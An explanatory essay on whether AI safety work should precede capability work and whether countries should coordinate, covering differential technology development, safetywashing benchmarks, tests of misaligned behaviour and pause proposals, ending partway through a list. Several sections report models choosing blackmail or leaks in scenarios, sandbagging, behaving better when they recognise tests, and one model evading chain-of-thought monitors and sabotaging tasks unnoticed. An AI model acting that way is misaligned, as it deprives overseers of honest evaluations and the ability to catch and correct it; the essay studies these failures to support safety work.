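# Ordering AI safety and capability work, and whether countries should move in step

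## The two questions and the ideas behind them

AI safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and stay under human control, while capability work is meant to make them able to do more. Anyone who funds, runs or regulates AI development has to decide whether safety work comes before further gains in capability, alongside them or after them. Governments also have to decide whether safety work should advance on one shared international timetable or on each country's own. Both decisions matter most at the frontier, which means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not.

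Whether safety work should come before capability work is a separate question from whether countries should move in step. A government could put safety first on a national timetable, setting and scheduling its own rules and research. For example, it could, without consulting other governments, forbid its companies to train a stronger system until they present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular step. Countries move in step whenever several of them adopt the same safety research, limits on pace or thresholds at about the same time. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which set safeguards, or a halt, become due. Moving in step doesn't have to slow development. Twenty governments could fund one laboratory to study deception in AI models and share everything it found while their companies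 went on training at full speed.

The arguments differ as well. A case for a particular order depends on how technologies affect one another, while a case for moving in step depends on whether one country's restraint achieves anything if its rival continues, and on whether verification is possible, meaning that one party can check that another is keeping to an agreement.

### Differential technological development

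The idea of ordering technologies for safety has old precedents. *Differential Technology Development*, by Anders Sandberg, traces it to the Mohists of Warring States China, who spread knowledge of siege defence to make aggressive war impractical. Its modern form comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), who started from doubts about bans. He thought somebody would probably build any technology with large commercial potential, because many states act independently and can see only part of what goes on. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could wipe out humanity. People can, however, influence how fast each technology arrives and, potentially, in what sequence.

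He used the term differential technological development for the resulting policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

Bostrom added that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are, which connects the question of order to the question of schedule. Elsewhere in the same paper, he argued for international action because reducing existential risk is a global public good, and a national law against a destructive technology adds little safety if a less scrupulous country develops it anyway. But he also held that advances which help attack and defence equally are beneficial when "responsible" countries make them, since they increase those countries' lead over potential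 enemies. The paper could therefore be used to support both treaties and attempts to get ahead of other countries.

The doubts about bans draw on a broader claim, which Bostrom (2009) named the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, research priorities can speed up one capability and delay another, but the neglected ones eventually arrive too, by an indirect route or because better instruments have made them easy. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if some physically possible capability is too hard to reach even with endless effort, or if people never develop one that they could have, even though research in general continues. Someone who expects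 research to stop can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will hold.

If it is true, the final inventory of technologies is fixed, but the outcome may still depend on the order in which they arrive and on the laws and institutions in place at the time. Sandberg gives the example of vaccination. He sees no strong reason why it had to come after long sea voyages, and if it had come first, it would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

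People disagree about how far bans can help with ordering. Sandberg's survey of past attempts finds that bans tend to hold when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides. Human reproductive cloning stayed rare largely because demand was low. Bans tend to fail when the technology is easy to move, many people want it and many parties have a say. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code got past them easily. Frontier AI fits neither pattern well, because training needs large, visible data centres but demand is enormous and a finished model is a set of files. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of imperfect bans. House locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. This argument is stronger for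 ordering than for outright prohibition, because a ban used for ordering only has to last until the safeguard is ready.

### Sorting technologies by their effect on risk

To act on any of this, a funder or regulator has to know which technologies to favour. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, a preprint on which Sandberg was a co-author, turned Bostrom's idea into a tool for research funding and regulation. In their own summary of it, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four categories:

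- Risk-increasing technologies harm society, either insidiously or through their potential to cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology so that it does less harm. Sandberg's examples include carbon capture on power plants and the coded locks fitted to nuclear weapons from the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the dangerous technology as it is. A vaccine does this for an engineered virus.
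- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

AI safety work, as defined at the start, is mostly safety technology, because it changes the AI system. Hardening hospital networks against AI-assisted intrusion would be defensive. A program that can only design proteins might substitute for a general system in a biology laboratory.

Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions for the approach. Somebody must be able to anticipate a technology's effects, and somebody must be able to alter its timing. They find that both conditions can sometimes be met, and they present the approach as one of several, without claiming that it replaces wider governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the categories but drops Bostrom's name for the idea. Both conditions seem to hold for encryption. Cryptographers already know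 that fully developed quantum computers will break nearly all the encryption now in use, and Sandberg describes the US National Security Agency, Google and others racing to install resistant methods first.

Anticipation is the weaker of the two conditions. Nielsen shows how often well-informed people disagree about what counts as defensive. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks protective. A vaccine becomes a weapon if one side withholds it. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is particularly hard to classify. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies to hasten, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps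 attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on it as protective. He proposes that diverse, independent evaluators regularly re-examine which technologies count as defensive. That seems right, though it is slow. Sandberg is more hopeful because he thinks people who disagree about a technology's overall merits often agree about what would make it safer.

Defence alone may also not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about accelerating defences while advanced AI spreads widely, because that strategy succeeds only if the defences work in every relevant domain and against every weapon of mass destruction. Effective vaccines, for example, would not stop a cyberattack on a power grid. Defences that worked in only some domains would still remove some risks.

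Speeding up protective work also takes less agreement than slowing down dangerous work. Sandberg draws here on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when any one of several actors can release something harmful, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it rises with their number. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same arithmetic helps a protective project, because one willing funder among ten is enough. A country can therefore get more safety work done by paying for it, but reducing capability work worldwide requires nearly everyone who could do it to hold back. Deciding which work should come first then also means considering whether countries should move in step.

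### Three reasons for wanting a technology later

People who want some AI capability to arrive later may want it for quite different reasons.

Ordering means wanting a particular safeguard to exist before a capability does, whatever the date. Someone who cares only about ordering would accept the capability next year if the safeguard came this year.

Gradualness is the idea that AI capability should increase in many small steps. Small steps give warning and leave time to work on safety once people can see roughly what the technology looks like. Delay can make progress less gradual. If developers stop training new models but keep stockpiling chips, they build up an overhang, unused potential that lets capability jump when the pause ends.

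Distance from now is the wish for more time in general, so that laws, norms and research nobody has planned yet can accumulate. This protection is less targeted than a specific safeguard but more robust, because it does not depend on guessing correctly which safeguard will matter.

An example shows the difference between changing when two technologies arrive and changing their order. Suppose that from 2028 AI will let unskilled people break into hospital networks, and that the defence that closes the holes will be ready in 2030. Hospitals are exposed for two years. Delaying both by five years only postpones this, because the attack arrives in 2033 and the defence still comes two years later, in 2035. Bringing the defence forward by three years, to 2027, puts it before the attack without delaying the AI capability.

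Slowing everything down proportionally is worse than that. Counting from 2026, the attack was two years away and the defence was four. At half speed, they would be four and eight years away, so the exposure would double from two years to four.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar result by another route. In its model, large organisations have capabilities A, which grow at a rate g each year, and small organisations, the ones likely to misuse them, trail by T years, so that their capabilities are a = A/(1 + g)ᵀ. If s stands for the safe share of new capabilities and o for the offensive share, the ratio of safe to offensive capability is

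sA / oa = (s/o) × (1 + g)ᵀ

which rises with g. Take a lag of ten years and equal shares. Growth of 4% a year gives a ratio of 1.48, and growth of 2% gives 1.22. A general slowdown shrinks the defenders' head start. If AI hands small organisations a fraction x of what they would otherwise lack, the ratio becomes

s / (o × [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)ᵀ])

and with x at one half the two figures fall to 1.19 and 1.10. Faster science still helps, but by less, and once x reaches 1 the pace makes no difference. The result depends on the assumption that the danger comes from those who lag behind. Where the leading developer's own system is the danger, the head start protects nobody.

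### Lasting risk and one-off risk

Those exposed hospitals face a risk that lasts as long as the attack exists without a defence. This is a state risk, which grows with time spent in a condition, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A risk of 1% a year reaches 26% over thirty years. A step risk arises once, from the passage to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the passage takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls step risk "transition risk", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord.

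AI poses both lasting and one-off risks. A model that can find flaws in software creates a risk that lasts until people fix those flaws. Switching on the first system able to escape human control would be a one-off risk, and waiting lowers it only if somebody uses the time to make the system safer.

The distinction matters because the two can favor opposite choices. Suppose the step to superintelligence carries a 5% chance of catastrophe today, while humanity runs a 0.1% chance each year from other dangers that a safe superintelligence would remove. A ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk from those other dangers, so it is worthwhile only if ten years of safety work bring the 5% down below roughly 4%. Sandberg reports this reasoning as a ground for a "cautious but speedy" approach and notes that it remains widely debated. It assumes that superintelligence would remove the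 other dangers, and he allows that its mere existence might add new ones. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also gives a reason not to count on developers' self-interest. It finds that actors who value mainly their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so better safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk.

### Leads, safety taxes and pace

For developers, these trade-offs take the form of a safety tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, in months of progress. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two extra months on safety and still be four months ahead. With a one-month lead, the same delay would put it behind, so it will be tempted to skip the safety work. Racing is when all developers give in to that temptation and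 develop capability as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety.

Pacing means slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it for good. A pause is a temporary halt to some or all capability work, and may be one way of pacing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the condition that calls for pacing as an inequality, τ(AI) < τ(response). Here τ(AI) is the time between consequential capability changes reaching deployment, and τ(response) is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. If a change arrives every two months and one team needs three months for each, the team finishes four of the six that arrive in a year. The inequality alone does not prove danger, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, a company may hold back deployment until controls are ready, and the size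 of each change matters as much as its frequency.

Both questions became practical in 2026. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expected full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years. By comparison, the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues took almost two years to get from preprint to journal. Even proposals for slowing down assume rapid change. Under Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) plan for the United States and China to slow AI development by agreement, economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. These forecasts may well prove too fast, but if Irving is even nearly right, work on a safeguard that takes three years to build needs to have started already. AI companies have also begun to act as though the order of work were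 in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training during the year, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace frontier AI development.

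## How to tell whether safety is keeping up with capability

Anyone who wants to pace AI development, or to put safety work first, needs a way to tell whether safety is keeping up with capability. Comparing the number of safety projects with the number of capability projects doesn't help much, because much of the research belongs to both.

### Work that belongs to both sides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI who were worried about safety began developing it in 2017, as a practical way to train AI towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also made models more useful to customers, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

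Paul Christiano, who led some of that research, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers couldn't work productively on harder safety problems until somebody had built the basic solution and seen how it failed, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, reused the same ingredients. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. In his view, avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated the models for longer and then caught up abruptly. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

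Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in capability. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact more to its free chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good models already were. He had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, though other commenters pointed out that their underlying data might also differ. Habryka's best counter-evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which he called "economically unviable". Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was somebody's guess.

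Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would go disproportionately to frontier work, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had changed the race a great deal. Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, which is true but applies equally to the commercial effect.

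The main question is whether an earlier start on the harder problems was worth a few weeks plus an unmeasured effect on racing. The evidence doesn't settle this. It does suggest that researchers' intentions are a poor guide to sorting safety work from capability work, and that the thing to measure is whether safety improved more than it would have from capability growth alone.

### Safetywashing

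Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure exactly that. They took 26 chat models and scored them on twelve capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the single direction along which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its capabilities score. Finally, they computed, for each safety benchmark,

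capabilities correlation = corr(capabilities score, safety score)

across the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 100% means that the safety benchmark ranks the models exactly as capability does, and −100% means that it ranks them in reverse. Ren and colleagues arranged all the scores so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
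|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
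| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four rows are in effect more capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. A company could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

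Their example of calibration shows how easily this happens. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

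A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If moral knowledge improves with scale, that is good news, and Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scaling won't fix. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be a poor one. The rows with negative correlations probably matter most for deciding how to order safety and capability work, since they show properties that get worse as models become more capable.

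Later results are less clear. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 that act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Scores on two exam-style capability benchmarks correlated at +0.60 with success on retail tasks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, which would mean that more capable models behaved worse. This negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, though the uncertainty is wide enough that even this change may be noise. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between developers. That fits the idea that safety depends partly on developers' choices, though the study can't show cause.

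They also found that one safety benchmark can't replace another. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at not carrying out harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. The first result may overstate the model's safety, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, which favours weak models. On another benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of 21 models on the headline score.

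Two other reviews of agent benchmarks reach somewhat different conclusions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) collects preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that progress in safety and capability is only partly correlated, and reports that safety training reduced vulnerability by considerably more than capability gains would predict. Both may be right, in which case greater capability doesn't automatically make models safer, but work on safety does.

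### Measuring capability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had by then reached "at least 16 hours". If the next model gets the same result, it won't show whether capability rose by a tenth or doubled.

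When the most advanced models hit the ceiling of existing tests, it is hard to compare the pace of AI with the pace of the response where the comparison matters most. This is arguably a warning in itself, since building tests that can measure a model is part of safety work.

Capability scores can be wrong in either direction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* notes that several of the most-cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits. A model can score too high by exploiting its knowledge that a task is a test, or too low by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). Sandbagging is the more dangerous error when a company's policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, because a capability the test misses won't trigger the safeguard.

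### Tests of misaligned behaviour

Researchers test for misaligned behaviour by putting a model in a simulated situation where it could do something its developer wouldn't want, and counting how often it does. The rates can vary widely between models. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

Developers also use such tests to compare one model with the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of progress, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

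Risk can stay the same or even rise while the rate of bad behaviour falls. If the rate halves but customers give the new model twice as many tasks, the number of incidents stays the same, and a more capable model may do more damage in each. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

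Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% report little more than a pass rate. To estimate how often failures would occur in real use, they multiplied one older model's failure rates by how often users make each kind of request. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hateful or toxic requests are also more common, so the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity. These estimates don't measure how bad each failure is. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks known and defined in advance, and that just two of the 210 look for wholly unforeseen ones. Good scores are therefore weak evidence about dangers that first appear in a new model.

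### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use. That is less certain if the model can tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that larger models were better at telling tests from real use.

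These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but not how often they consider the matter unprompted or whether they act on it. The real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues also found that scores shifted depending on which model had written the transcripts.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite separate work in which OpenAI's o3 developed this kind of reasoning from capability training alone. The second finding is more worrying because it suggests that ordinary capability work can unintentionally make safety tests less trustworthy.

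Counting how often models mention being tested probably misses a lot of their awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In every model, they found internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested. A model that was just as aware but mentioned it less often might have passed.

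A model's awareness that it is being tested sometimes seems to change its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress this awareness, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. At least some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if a model behaves differently in tests, we cannot tell from its behaviour there whether it is confused by their unusual style or behaving well to serve some other aim.

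A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't invalidate every test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that if a test uses the same tasks as real deployment, anything in those tasks that makes a model suspicious will also do so in real use, so the test remains representative. The problem is features that only tests have. Developers can reduce these by building tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks, but they can't easily do so for rare and catastrophic situations.

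### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or other AI systems can read it and may catch a bad intention before the model acts on it. How well this works is called monitorability. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described such monitoring as a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

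OpenAI reports that monitorability has fallen with its Astra model. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation as saying that monitorability is significantly lower at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop.

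OpenAI gives three reasons to be cautious about these findings. They come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it saw no evidence of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. These points are fair, but one of the main ways of checking Astra's behaviour has got worse, so the drop in flagged violations could partly reflect misconduct that the monitors missed. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond the written reasoning.

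OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses "looped Transformers", a design that runs information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, which lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about competitors copying and extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. One company can keep its own models readable, but if that makes them perform worse, the company bears a safety tax that its rivals don't.

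### Money and staff

Comparing spending and headcount seems simplest, and it can reveal neglect. If a developer doubles its capability budget and leaves its safety team unchanged, its priorities are fairly clear. But the comparison depends on how work is sorted, and a company could count its whole RLHF team as safety. Developers also may not publish their costs. OpenAI says it uses tools to monitor all of Astra's external work for signs of misalignment, at "significant compute cost", but its overview doesn't give a figure. Even an accurate ratio would measure effort rather than results, since equal budgets won't produce equal progress if one safety problem takes ten times as much work as another.

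Someone deciding whether capability work should slow down can usually learn more from whether each measure rises or falls from one model to the next than from its level.

| Measure | Sign that safety is falling behind | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | Scores stay flat or fall as models become more capable | About half of those that Ren and colleagues studied mostly track capability; different benchmarks rank the same models differently |
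| Capability evaluations | New models exceed what the tests can measure, or gain dangerous abilities before safeguards exist | Flawed tasks distort scores; a model may underperform on purpose |
| Tests of misaligned behaviour | Serious misbehaviour becomes more frequent, or each incident does more harm | A lower rate can hide greater total harm; the model may recognise the test |
| Evaluation awareness | Models get better at spotting tests and behave worse when they don't suspect one | Models may be aware and say nothing; awareness alone doesn't prove a change in behaviour |
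| Readability of reasoning | Monitors miss more misconduct with each new model | Results under instructions to evade may overstate everyday risk; clean reasoning may be incomplete |
| Spending and staff | Capability budgets grow much faster than safety budgets | Companies choose what to count as safety; money doesn't guarantee results |

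## Whether to hold capability back or use it to make safety progress

When the measures show that safety is falling behind, a developer or government can hold capability back until safety work catches up, or keep advancing capability and use stronger AI to speed that work up. People on both sides mostly agree that safeguards should exist before the most dangerous systems do, but they disagree about how to get them.

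| | Hold capability back | Use capability for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Where safety progress comes from | Time to do the research | Stronger systems, both to study and to do research |
| Mistake its supporters fear most | Building something that nobody can correct afterwards | Spending years on methods that don't work on the real systems |
| What they ask of developers | Stop or slow down until there is proof of safety | Keep advancing, and spend much of the gain on safety |
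| Main weakness | The proof may be impossible to get without the systems | The gain may go into still more capability |

### Waiting for proof

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may not work for very advanced AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and the belief did little harm before experiments overturned it. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after deploying it, when the damage could be irreversible. Alignment research, the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would then have to get its most important answers right the first time.

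Some of the preparation is also slow for reasons that have nothing to do with computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that passing laws and reaching political agreements take time however good the technology gets. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

The best-known call to wait is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable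 doubt". After that, developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, though the letter didn't say who would judge whether that confidence was justified.

No leading developer paused. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

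The same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public firmly supported going ahead. The statement is narrower than the 2023 letter because it covers only superintelligence. It is also stricter, because the prohibition would last until both conditions were met, while a six-month pause could end with nothing solved.

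Scientists may need evidence from systems close to superintelligence before they can agree on anything, so a prohibition that also kept developers from reaching those systems might never end. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. One that exempts national security may push the work into military programmes, which are more secretive. Even an unsuccessful call for a pause can do harm, because if no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. The 2023 letter calling for a pause probably did some of this harm.

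Supporters of waiting can reply that a lack of evidence is a reason not to build. If nobody can tell whether a system is safe, a rule that stops its construction is working as intended. This argument is more convincing the more dangerous the system seems. Bostrom describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, as regarding superintelligence as almost certain doom, and on that view even a very long wait is worthwhile. Someone who puts the danger at 5% will want to know what the wait achieves. Policies based on thresholds are partly meant to satisfy both.

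### Learning from stronger systems

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they give a fair account of the case for moving ahead. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study. Highly capable systems could also do research themselves. If safety progress depends mostly on having better AI, slowing AI also slows safety progress, and the delay gains little. The history of RLHF gives this argument some support, at least if Christiano is right that researchers had to build the basic method before they could see how it failed.

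Bostrom takes the idea furthest, expecting a "safety windfall" once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then run it under constraints and look for the ways it fails, perhaps with its help. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In his models, it can therefore be worth following a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards that system and then pausing before anyone deploys it widely.

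The windfall is an assumption, and it requires a developer to stop when its system is most valuable. Bostrom thinks the best candidate is a frontrunner that uses its lead to take precautions, but he admits that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months.

Moving ahead also avoids an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up during a pause. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If developers stopped training for two years but kept acquiring chips at that rate, they would return with sixteen times as much computing power. Their next model might then make four steps of progress at once, giving people no chance to get used to the models in between. In the worst case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until dangerous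 models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern them.

The size of an overhang depends on what the pause covers. Investors may buy fewer chips if nobody can use them for training, and a pause that also limits chip production would leave a smaller stockpile. Some improvements in method come from training large models, and those would stop during the pause.

Gan, an economist, shows that growing computing power can help a policy of putting safety first. In this model, a lab normally spends half its computing power on capability research. If it spends the first year entirely on safety research while its computing power quadruples, it can then follow its original development path a year late, using only one eighth of its computing power for capability and putting the savings into more safety work. The overhang of extra computing power does harm only if the lab uses it to catch up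 with its old schedule. This kind of pause therefore needs someone to keep holding the pace down after it ends.

In Gan's scenario, a plan along these lines reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and depend on safety research being productive enough for the plan to work. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

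Developers may also not keep a promise to spend capability gains on safety. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and cite a report that it never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised.

### AI systems as safety researchers

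By August 2026 there was better evidence that AI can do part of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open-weight models:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection)
- power seeking
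- deception
- unsupported claims (hallucination)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

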